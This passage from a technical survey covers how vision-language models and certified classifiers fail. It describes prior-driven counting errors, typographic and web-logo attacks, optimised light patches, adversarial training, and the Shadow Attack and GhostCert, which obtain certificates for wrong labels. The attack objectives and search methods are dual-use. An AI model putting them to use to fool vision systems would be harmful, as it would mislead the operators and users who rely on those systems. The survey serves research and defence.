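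The type of error is more informative than the pairs alone, since a model that cannot count may still get the usual picture right from memory. A model that merely counted badly would spread its errors over different numbers. If it chose at random among the three wrong options, a third of its errors would be the usual count. If it was always off by one, the share could be about half for a picture with only one part added. The observed share was 77%, and it was 74% when the models had to supply a number themselves, so the list of options did not create the effect.

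Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when two parts were visible to 20% when there were seven or more. Accuracy on the usual pictures did not fall this way, because a model that knows how many legs a spider has does not need to count them. Large counts therefore make models seem to rely on prior knowledge more than they do. This may explain why results for flags differ between the two tests. Models averaged 78% on CounterCount's altered flags, where a typical edit adds a second red circle to the Japanese flag, but 9% on VLMBias's, which include altered versions of the 12-star European Union flag.

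Accuracy varied widely by subject. The models were right about 82% of the altered houses but only 20% of the altered bugs, for which they gave the usual count 73% of the time. The prior should be much stronger for bugs, because having six legs is part of what defines an insect, while the number of chimneys varies from cottage to cottage. But some of the gap must come from harder counting, since a bug's legs are thin and outnumber a cottage's chimneys.

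Models also gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64–67% of the time) than when one had been added (22–36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. The usual count can also be a reasonable answer when a part seems to be missing, because one leg often hides another in photographs and a dog with three visible legs usually has four. Hidden legs cannot justify an answer of four when five are visible.

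The two tests also gave different results on model size. In VLMBias, larger open models gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones from the same family, and Vo and colleagues suggested that more knowledge brings more bias. In CounterCount, larger models were generally more accurate on altered pictures and less biased, except for Gemma-3. CounterCount is the better evidence on this question because VLMBias compared only two pairs of models by size.

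### What triggers the usual answer

Alzahrani and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to find out why the models fall back on the usual count. The table shows the effect of each change on the results for the altered pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Accuracy | Answers giving the usual count | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic name in the question | Almost none | Almost none | 16 |
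| Surroundings blurred | +4.3 | −4.8 | 16 |
| Warning that pictures may be altered | +4.3 | −4.8 | 16 |
| Thinking mode | +3.8 | −3.2 | 4 |
| More attention to the counted parts | +3.3 | −4.0 | 14 |

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the written name is not the main trigger and the models must recognise the parrot from the picture. The language model could still supply the fact that parrots have two legs from its own training, once the vision encoder has passed it a recognisable parrot. Alzahrani and colleagues' inference that this knowledge comes from the vision side therefore does not follow.

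When Vo and colleagues put the subject's name into the VLMBias questions, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini fell by an average of 4.75 points. Most of the drop came from the chess pieces and flags. The two models' accuracy on animal legs was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall further.

Blurring tests whether models miscount parts because they recognise the whole subject. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and heavily blurred everything else, including the rest of the animal. The models counted slightly more accurately, so their errors cannot come entirely from failing to see the parts, which had not changed. But the improvement may not be due to weaker recognition alone, since keeping only the legs sharp also shows the model where to look. The small size of the improvement is also hard to interpret, because a sharp leg or feather still identifies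 a bird, so the models could often recognise the subject anyway.

A model might also take the question to be about parrots in general. The warning was meant to rule out this reading by stating that some images were digitally altered and ending, "Count only what you actually see." Average accuracy rose to only 53.8%, so misreading the question can explain only a small part of the failure. The warning hardly changed human scores, but the qualifying round had in effect already warned everyone. Vo and colleagues similarly found that an instruction to ignore prior knowledge added less than 2 points.

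The main runs had reasoning switched off, so the models may have erred because they answered too fast. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by turning on thinking mode for two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma-4 models, with up to 16,384 tokens each time. The gain was 3.8 points, too small for haste to be the main cause of these four models' errors. It comes from a single run with some randomness in the answers, so the figures for individual models are uncertain. It is also weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, which had no thinking run. Reasoning helped GPT-5 considerably against pasted flags, so the benefit may depend on the model or the task.

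The last test changed the models' internal attention. Attention weights come from scores $z_j$, one for each token, through the formula

$$A_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Adding $\log\alpha$ to the scores of the tokens that show the counted parts multiplies their weight by α before the division. With α = 3, parts that had received 5% of the attention would receive about 14%. Alzahrani and colleagues did this in the 5–10% of attention heads (the parallel units that compute such weights) that already gave the most attention to the right region. In some settings they also blocked the rest of the picture in those heads.

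The flag study had no intervention of this kind. Here, the intervention raised accuracy in all 14 open-weight models, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. Attention can only reweight what the vision encoder has passed on, so the encoder must have kept some information about the parts in at least some of the failed pictures.

The gain is probably somewhat inflated. For each model, Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings and reported the best one, apparently chosen on the same pictures they used for testing. The average gain of 3.3 points is about 18 pictures out of 554. They state that the method adds no information, but a person had marked where the edited parts were, which a model does not normally know.

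None of the five changes recovers much more than a tenth of the 42-point drop, so recognition, wording, haste and attention each explain at most a little of it when changed alone. Nobody has reported the effect of combining all the helpful changes.

### Information that does not reach the answer

The attention test suggests that models hold visual information they do not use. Vo and colleagues looked for that information directly in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open VLM. They took the numbers $h$ that its vision encoder produces for a picture and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones:

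$$P(\text{five legs}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the VLM unchanged. On 696 new pictures, the probe was right 95.26% of the time. The complete model, using the same encoder, was right 49.71% of the time, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. A probe on the last layer of the language model still scored 89.08%, so most of the information about the number of legs was still present just before the model produced its answer.

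In VLMBias, the five-legged animals went through an extra round of editing. If the same was true here, the probe may have learned to detect traces of that editing instead of counting legs. Vo and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by using plain pictures of four or five rectangles, for which no model has a usual count. The probe scored 99.42% and the complete model 65.52%. So the model loses information about the count before it answers, even when it has no prior expectation, and this model, whose language part has only half a billion parameters, is poor at counting in general. Only the further fall from 66% to 50% on the animal images, together with the near-constant answer "four", suggests that knowledge about animals affects the answer.

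Cropping the animal pictures to the legs supports this reading. The model then called 78% of the five-legged animals four-legged, down from 99%, but accuracy also fell, to 42%.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini two labelled examples, one with a normal number of legs and one with an extra leg, and added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, but it could have achieved much of this gain without counting, because 68 of the 91 animals have five legs and it might have repeated the number from the five-legged example. With the same help, o4-mini gave the usual count in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but it was right only 8% of the time.

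VLMs trained to point at objects do much better. Moondream-2B, with only two billion parameters, lists the position of each leg it finds, and the length of the list is the answer. It counted correctly for 74% of the altered animals, while the five large commercial models averaged 2%. Molmo-72B reached 90% in the cases where it pointed. So a VLM can extract the number of legs from these pictures, and training for the task matters more than size. Telling an ordinary model to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the instruction is no substitute for the training. The pointing models did much worse on altered logos, where Moondream scored 17% and Molmo-72B 9%.

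The evidence on attention is also more complicated than the claim that models fail to look. In CounterCount, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it did not. But the correct and incorrect answers were for different pictures, and parts that are easier to count may also attract more attention. Vo and colleagues show that the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to all five circles of an altered Audi logo but still answered "four". The two findings are compatible if attention helps but is not sufficient, as Zhao and colleagues found for medical scans.

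### Scores from newer models

VLMBias scores have risen quickly but unevenly since 2025. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which averaged 30.72%. It was right about 85% of the altered chess positions but only 5% of the altered animals. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, reported the higher scores in two comparisons published alongside its own models. Its *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists the first four scores below, and the others are from the later comparison.

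| Model | VLMBias score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 73.5 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 |
| Seed2.0 Lite (April version) | 80.6 |

Ordinary counting ability does not explain these differences. On CountBench, a test of everyday counting, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 91.0, Seed1.8 scored 96.3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, according to the model card. GPT-5.1 was about 6 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on CountBench but 29 points behind on VLMBias. The older tests are not solved either. The best of the six models in the card scored 69.9 on HallusionBench.

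Small differences in VLMBias scores mean little. The card lists 24.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Vo and colleagues measured 16.02%, so the two groups must have run or scored the test differently. That discrepancy is far too small to explain the rise from about 20 to 80. Better vision and more effective reasoning may both have contributed. Developers may also have trained on similar pictures, because VLMBias and its code have been public since 2025.

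CounterCount would be a useful check, because its pictures are newer and cover far more subjects. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 scored low on it, but they ran with reasoning off, while several of the models in the table ran with it on, so their scores do not contradict the high ones on VLMBias. Both models date from the middle of 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Alzahrani and colleagues tested none of those, so it is unknown how far the problem persists in the best models of late 2026.

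## Logos, words and light added to a scene

In the tests with flags, backgrounds and extra legs, researchers chose each change in advance because they expected it to confuse a model. An attacker can instead try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. This kind of search can find cues that few people would guess, such as the word "BING", which can make a model mistake another company's aircraft for a Boeing.

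### Words written on the picture

The older typographic attack needs no search. An attacker writes the name of a wrong class on or beside an object, and the model gives that name as its answer. A clock next to a note that reads "taxi" is still a clock, so the change preserves the correct answer.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words. In a second version of each photograph, the researchers covered the word with the note's own colour, so the two versions differ only in the writing. The models had to choose between the object and the written word, a task where random guessing would score 50%.

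Nearly every answer was correct when the word was covered. When it was visible, the accuracy of the 99 CLIP-style models fell by an average of 26 percentage points, though the drop varied widely between models.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
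| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The same models could tell the clock from the taxi when the word was covered, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain these errors. OpenAI's CLIP scored well below 50%, so it chose the word more often than the object.

The three LLaVA models all use this CLIP network as their vision encoder, yet the largest was right 85% of the time. The encoder must therefore pass on enough information to identify most of the objects, even though comparing CLIP's embeddings favours the word. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger language model. In a preliminary experiment, they also gave LLaVA an encoder that was less affected by the notes, but this did not clearly make it more robust and lowered its overall performance.

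GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and their developers have since replaced both. A plain written word was already a weak attack on GPT-4o, at least when the question offered only two answers.

### Captions that repeat the words in a picture

Models learn to rely on text in images because web captions often repeat it. The caption of a book cover usually contains the title, so a model can match the two by reading the cover, without recognising anything drawn on it. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how common this is in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images used to train many open CLIP models. A text-recognition program found text in 54.6% of the images. For about 61% of those images, the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly. Across the whole collection, about 15% of caption words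 also appeared in the image, or 30% when the count allowed for misread letters.

They then erased the writing and used OpenAI's CLIP to measure how well each picture still matched its caption. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas of similar shape elsewhere in the picture lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the words. LAION's creators had kept only image-caption pairs that scored above 0.28 with the same model. Their filter therefore favoured captions that repeat the text in the picture, and models trained on the collection learned from those captions.

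Training experiments support this explanation. Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different parts of LAION. Those trained on captions that repeat words visible in the image became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability on other image tasks. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models of the same design trained on different data. A model trained on an unfiltered pool of web images was right on 88.7% of the sticky-note pictures, while one trained on the part of the pool that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly was right on 71.2%.

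Several defences target written class names. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) leaves CLIP unchanged and inserts a learned token before the class name in each candidate text. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the model further to prefer the true caption to one naming the written word. This training raised accuracy by up to 19.63 points over the best earlier defence in the comparison. Both methods assume that the defender knows to expect a class name written in the picture.

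### Searching the web for misleading marks

In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched for marks that push a model towards a chosen class without spelling out its name. These web artefacts include words that only resemble or suggest the class, logos and other graphics that contain text, and graphics with no text.

The roughly 87,000 candidates came from a public collection of web images. The researchers pasted candidates onto pictures from other classes and kept those that most often moved the answer to the target class. Ten pictures per class were enough to rank the candidates, and the method requires only a model's answers. The researchers measured the final success rates on separate pictures, so the rates do not merely reflect luck in the search.

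Some of these marks are real evidence. An Airbus logo suggests that an aircraft is an Airbus, much as a flag beside a dish suggests where the dish comes from. The word "Retirement" is a weak clue that the person in a picture is old. "BING" probably works because the model reads it as "Boeing". Other marks work through false associations that the models have learned. Basketball team logos push models towards "Boeing", perhaps because of their round or winglike shapes, and brown logos push them towards "brown hair".

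A pasted mark could also cause an error by hiding something important. Qraitem and colleagues therefore covered the same spot with a blank patch and kept only the pictures that the model still labelled correctly. If $N$ pictures pass this check, the success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i^{\text{mark}})=c^*\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{\text{blank}})=c_i\big],$$

where $c^*$ is the attacker's target class, $c_i$ is the correct class and the bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold. The check also excludes pictures that the model could not label in the first place, so the rate measures how often a mark overrides a correct answer. ConfusedTourist has no such check.

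In the best cases, success rates reached 90% for single marks and nearly 100% for some combinations of text and graphics. Text worked best on average, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without it. The researchers tested CLIP, LLaVA and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not. CLIP was the most vulnerable. Training on DataComp, a more carefully filtered web dataset, helped only slightly.

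Marks found with one model also worked on others, with success rates of up to 90%, so an attacker does not need to run the search on the target. Success rates dropped most when the target was SigLIP, but many attacks still succeeded. None of these experiments involved a large commercial model, and the sticky-note results suggest that such models would resist the textual marks better.

Qraitem and colleagues found that larger encoders were more vulnerable to text, which they attribute to these encoders' better ability to read it. Westerhoff and colleagues found no relation between size and vulnerability among their 99 models, but models that cut the picture into smaller patches were generally easier to mislead. The largest of the three encoders in the artefact study also has the smallest patches, so patch size may explain the result.

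Attacks on judgements about people, such as age, gender or whether someone is smiling, succeeded more often than attacks on judgements about aircraft or countries. The researchers suggest this is because text on the web often appears with people. The number of possible answers may matter too, because a small shift is enough to change "smiling" to "frowning" when those are the only two options.

Each mark was about a tenth of the picture's size. If that refers to width and height, a mark on a 224 × 224 pixel picture covers about 500 pixels. Changing each of their colour values by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 19, five times the ceiling for smoothing at σ = 1. Smaller and more transparent marks worked less well, although text lost the least effectiveness.

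### Describing the mark to the model

Earlier work had made typographic attacks less effective by mentioning the writing in the prompt. If somebody has written "cat" on a picture of a dog, the candidate text "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a dog with cat written on it". Qraitem and colleagues extended this defense to graphics. For CLIP-style models, one program reads any text in the picture, another describes any logo, for example as "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol", and the system adds both results to the candidate texts. LLaVA can write the description itself before answering.

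With CLIP, the defence probably works because the added words match the mark equally well in every candidate text, so the mark does less to favour one class over another.

The defence reduced success rates by up to 15%. This could mean percentage points or a share of the original rate, but the difference is small for the strongest attacks, since a rate of 90% would fall to 75% or 76.5%. The defence helped least against graphics without text, but text remained the most effective attack even with the defence. The defence also depends on noticing the mark and describing it neutrally. A caption that called a red and white logo "Japanese-looking" would repeat the false association.

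### A patch of coloured light

A patch of coloured light can also change a model's answer, although it usually lacks the kind of meaning that models learn from the web for logos and words. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, added a single half-transparent triangle to each picture. A search program varied its position, size, shape and colour to make the model less confident in the correct label.

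They used 300 photographs of common objects from *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which had earlier attacked models by relighting whole scenes with an image generator. The table gives the share of photographs that four CLIP-style models labelled correctly, choosing from 80 labels.

| Model | Unaltered | Random relighting | Optimised relighting | Optimised triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
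| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

Relighting with randomly placed lamps caused between a third and two thirds as much loss as relighting with optimised lamps. Some of the loss from random lamps may itself come from the generator altering the object, as with the blended flags. The triangle avoids this problem because everything outside it stays the same. But Zhao and colleagues report no results for random triangles, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from the search and how much any coloured triangle would have caused.

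The models labelled at least 93% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so they could recognise the objects. A learned false association does not fully explain the errors either. One model labelled a bed as a kite, and a generative model described a swan as a kite. Kites are often bright triangles, so in such cases the models may have taken the added shape for a kite and named it instead of the real object. Other errors, such as reading a clock at 12:43 as 3:00, do not fit this explanation.

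The researchers also tested six generative models, including LLaVA, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, on pictures optimised against CLIP-style encoders, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. On questions about the pictures, scores fell from 64% to 26% for LLaVA 1.6 and from 63% to 6% for one version of BLIP-2. Caption scores fell less, from 72.1% to 56.3% for LLaVA 1.6. One model counted "about 100 bears" in a picture of three. All six models are several years old, so their results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

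The triangle is a large change in pixel terms. It can cover at most about 5% of a square picture, but if it changes each colour value there by 0.25, the ℓ2 distance is about 22. Brightness certificates would not apply to a coloured patch either, because they usually cover a uniform change to the whole picture.

### The same light in a real room

In the physical trials, Zhao and colleagues shone a torch through coloured plastic and a paper cut-out onto real objects and filmed them for 5 to 7 seconds. EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP mislabelled a larger share of the video frames than OpenAI's CLIP, whose attention stayed mostly on the object. In the digital test, OpenAI's CLIP had been the easiest to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest. The digital scores therefore do not reliably predict which model is safer in a real room, at least for the objects they filmed.

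One likely reason for the difference is that the digital triangle only approximates light. It can blend a dark colour into the picture and so darken the surface, which a torch cannot do. For the physical trials, the researchers limited the search to colours they had measured with the camera.

For generative models, the evidence from the physical trials consists of selected frames in which the attack worked. In one, a model described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink", and in another, a model mistook a backpack for a vase. These frames prove that such errors can happen, but not how often. The paper also calls this the first physical attack on VLMs, which is true only if attacks using handwritten notes are excluded. In 2023, *Defense-Prefix* had already introduced RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of real objects with misleading words attached.

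Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people still interpret the altered scenes correctly. They limited the triangle's size and opacity to keep it inconspicuous, and note that a larger one starts to look like an object blocking the view. Most people would probably still recognise a bed partly covered by a translucent triangle. But many objects in such photographs are small, and a triangle covering 5% of the picture could cover one completely.

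Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, rather than people, rate how natural their pictures looked. On a four-point scale, the original photographs averaged 3.65 and the optimised ones about 2.1. A picture can look unnatural and still be easy to recognise, so these scores do not show whether the correct answer stayed the same. Human labels, like those Song and colleagues collected for their generated pictures, would show that.

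### Whether training against pixel changes helps

A common defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. For each training picture, a program looks for the small pixel change that hurts the model most, and the model learns to answer correctly despite it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, $L_\theta$ measures its error on picture $x_i$ with correct text $y_i$, and ε limits the change to each pixel value. Two methods, TeCoA and FARE, adapt this approach to fine-tune an existing CLIP model on ImageNet. TeCoA trains the model to match altered pictures to their class names. FARE, introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), trains the vision encoder to give an altered picture nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. Staying close to the original embeddings makes the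 encoder easier to use inside a generative model.

Hosseini and Poovendran's recolouring and Engstrom and colleagues' rotations had already defeated ordinary classifiers trained in this way. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same holds for VLMs, using 22 models, six of which were TeCoA or FARE versions of CLIP. These six averaged 31.6% on RTA-100 and 34.17% on ImageNet-A, both below standard CLIP's scores. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that an older type of classifier got wrong, although people recognise about 90% of them.

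*Double Visual Defense* (2025) allows a closer comparison because the first five models in the table below share a network design and starting point. The pixel attack could change each value by up to 4/255.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet under pixel attack | ImageNet-A | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 75.5% | not given | 70.8% | 77.9% |
| TeCoA, ε = 2/255 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 32.5% | 50.2% |
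| FARE, ε = 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 40.6% | 70.5% |
| TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 37.8% |
| FARE, ε = 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 63.8% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | 72.8% | not given | 46.5% | 89.6% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 91.7% |

A higher-resolution version of OpenAI's CLIP scored 0% under the pixel attack, so fine-tuning gave protection against the changes it was designed for. But accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by 30 to 51 points. For both TeCoA and FARE, the drop was larger when training used larger pixel changes.

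This loss mostly reflects weaker recognition. The photographs in ImageNet-A contain no added misleading cues, and the fine-tuned models also got worse at naming car models in ordinary photographs. *Double Visual Defense* attributes the losses to overfitting, since ImageNet is much narrower than the web data CLIP was originally trained on. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) likewise describes TeCoA as generalising poorly to tasks outside its fine-tuning data. The loss was much larger on ImageNet-A than on cars, perhaps because a small disturbance is enough to make a model misclassify an unusual photograph that it had only narrowly classified correctly.

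The low score on RTA-100 could mean that the fine-tuned models follow written words more readily or that they recognise the objects less well. Reading tests support the second explanation. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, LLaVA scored 37.0% with the original CLIP encoder but 26.2% with FARE and 19.5% with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. A model that reads less well should be harder to mislead with words, unless it also recognises the object less well. To settle the question, researchers would need to test the fine-tuned models on the same objects with the words covered, as Westerhoff and colleagues did with their sticky notes. Heat maps by Jia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning spreads the model's attention more evenly, but the text still attracts it.

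Their audit also tested pictures of animals that an image generator drew from prompts that a search program had refined until a classifier failed. One prompt asked for two green dogs wearing clothes and stretching on a foggy day. Standard CLIP, choosing from ten possible animals, identified the right one in 38.25% of the pictures. The researchers used CLIP itself to check that the pictures still matched the intended animal, and they report no check by people, so some of the errors may come from pictures that do not clearly show the animal.

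SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, did best overall in the audit, although it had no special training against pixel attacks. The original SigLIP also resisted sticky notes and web artefacts better than CLIP. The choice of model and training data therefore seems to help more against these changes than fine-tuning on pixel attacks.

ΔCLIP, the last model in the table, shows that a model can resist pixel changes without losing as much performance elsewhere. Its developers used adversarial training from the start, on a large web collection instead of ImageNet. It resisted the pixel attack best and nearly matched OpenCLIP on ImageNet-A, though it remained far below OpenAI's CLIP. It is also larger than either model and takes higher-resolution input, so its scores do not isolate the effect of the training. On this evidence, adversarial training on pixel changes does harm when added by fine-tuning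 on ImageNet and may be roughly neutral when done from scratch on broad data. Neither approach clearly improves performance on semantic changes.

*Double Visual Defense* also tests larger pixel changes, of up to 16/255. The researchers trained a version of LLaVA to resist pixel attacks, then searched for changes that would make it output a chosen sentence. The resulting noise began to contain visible pieces of that sentence. Against a model that resists meaningless noise, the search had produced a crude typographic attack, although it was not designed to put text in the image. The researchers suggest adding pictures with misleading text to the training, but they had not yet tried this.

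## Certificates issued for wrong answers

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against changes that nobody has tried, whereas a certificate covers every change within its radius. But the certificate proves only that the model's answer stays the same within that radius, not that the answer is correct.

A classifier that ignores its input and always returns "cat" would qualify for a certificate of unlimited radius on every picture, because no change to the picture can alter its answer. On CIFAR10, where the ten classes are equally common, 90% of these certificates would be for wrong answers. Randomized smoothing would certify this classifier too. It would label all 100,000 noisy copies of a picture "cat" and earn the maximum radius of 3.8σ even when that answer is wrong, because the radius formula does not involve the correct label.

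Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, make the same point about certificates in general. A model that is confidently wrong about a picture stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. To certify correctness, a system would need the right answer while the model is in use, and they know of no method that comes close. Researchers have the right answers for their test pictures, so they usually report certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the model labels correctly and with a certificate. The constant classifier scores 10% on this measure. Once a model is in use, its operator sees the certificates but not the correct labels.

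Real classifiers also receive certificates for wrong answers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports the share of unattacked ImageNet pictures that were certified at σ = 0.5, and the share that were both certified and correctly classified. The last column of the table is calculated from these two figures.

| Model | Radius | Certificate | Certificate and correct label | Certificates on wrong labels |
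|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% |
| Denoiser and transformer | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 30% |
| Denoiser and transformer | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 19% |

At radius 0.25, the newer system, which removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying, certified 14 percentage points more of the pictures than the older ResNet-50 classifier. But certified accuracy rose by less than 2 points, so nearly all the additional certificates were for wrong answers. The newer system also used five times as many noisy copies, which makes certificates slightly easier to obtain but does not affect whether the label is right.

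For both models, answers certified with a larger radius were wrong less often. A large radius on an ordinary picture is therefore some evidence that the label is correct, and an operator might be tempted to treat it as such.

### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can produce a large certified radius for a wrong label. An ordinary attack can stop as soon as the label changes, which may leave the picture so close to the boundary between two classes that its noisy copies receive different labels. Their Shadow Attack continues until most of the noisy copies receive the same wrong label, which the smoothed classifier then certifies.

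For a chosen wrong label $\bar y$, the attack searches for the change δ that minimises

$$L_{\bar y}(x+\delta)+\lambda_{1}\,TV(\delta)+\lambda_{2}\,C(\delta)+\lambda_{3}\,D(\delta).$$

The first term is small when the classifier assigns the wrong label to the noisy copies. The attack used 400 copies at a time. The other three terms are penalties that keep the change hard to notice, and the λs set their relative weights. $TV$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, which makes the change smooth. $C$ limits the average change in each colour channel, so the whole picture does not become much lighter or darker. $D$ penalises differences between the changes to red, green and blue, which keeps δ close to grey.

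The result looks like a faint shadow, but its norm can be large because it covers so many pixels. Darkening every value in a 224 × 224 image by 0.034, about 9 of the usual 256 brightness levels, gives an ℓ2 norm of 13, more than three times the ceiling for smoothing at σ = 1.

The attack always produced a wrong label on pictures where the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A stricter version that allowed only grey changes succeeded 98.5% of the time. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook. The table compares the average certified radii of natural and attacked pictures.

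| Dataset | σ | Natural pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR10, the attacked pictures had larger radii than the unattacked ones at every noise level, so an operator who trusted larger radii more would have preferred the wrong answers. On ImageNet, their radii were barely larger at σ = 0.25 and clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels. Ghiasi and colleagues state that attacked pictures have larger radii on average, but this is true only of CIFAR10 and the lowest noise level on ImageNet. The results differ possibly because they tried every wrong class on CIFAR10 but, to save computation, only ten of the 999 on ImageNet, and so may have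 missed classes that would have given larger radii. Even so, an operator who required a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 would have accepted a typical attacked picture.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a stronger defence, a smoothed CIFAR10 classifier that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples. At σ = 0.5, this training raised the average certified radius of natural pictures from 0.47 to 0.60, but attacked pictures still had a higher average, 0.65.

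Certificates from bound propagation have the same weakness, although they involve no random sampling. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked 34 CIFAR10 networks that other researchers had trained for this kind of certificate. When the certificate had to cover changes of up to 8/255 per value, the networks on average gave a correct, certified label to 28% of natural pictures and a wrong, certified label to about 33% of attacked pictures. For a limit of 2/255, the figures were about 44% and 48%. The paper's text puts the last figure at roughly 15%, which does not match its table. Some of the attacked pictures may have had wrong labels before the attack, so the rates for attacked pictures probably overstate how many correct answers the attack overturned.

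### GhostCert: smaller changes in chosen regions

The Shadow Attack alters the whole picture. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, a different group from the one behind VLMBias, asked whether a smaller change in part of the picture would be enough. Their attack, GhostCert, first divides the picture into regions that follow the outlines of objects, using an existing segmentation program. A heat map then shows which regions matter most to the classifier, and the attack combines the five highest-ranked ones into a mask $m$. The search changes only the pixels inside this mask:

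$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_i L\big(f(x+\eta_i+\delta\odot m),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\odot m\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\eta_i$ is the random noise in one copy, and $\odot m$ removes everything outside the mask. The attack replaces the Shadow Attack's three penalties with a fixed limit ε on the size of the change, which the researchers set at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If a mask covers a fifth of a 224×224-pixel picture, a change of size 4 alters each value inside it by about 0.023 on average, or 6 brightness levels.

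The researchers tested three certified defences on ImageNet: ordinary smoothing with one ResNet-50, smoothing with an ensemble of three such networks, and DensePure, which places a diffusion denoiser before a large transformer. For each combination of model and noise level σ, they started from 100 pictures with correct certified labels. The attacker had full access to the model and knew σ.

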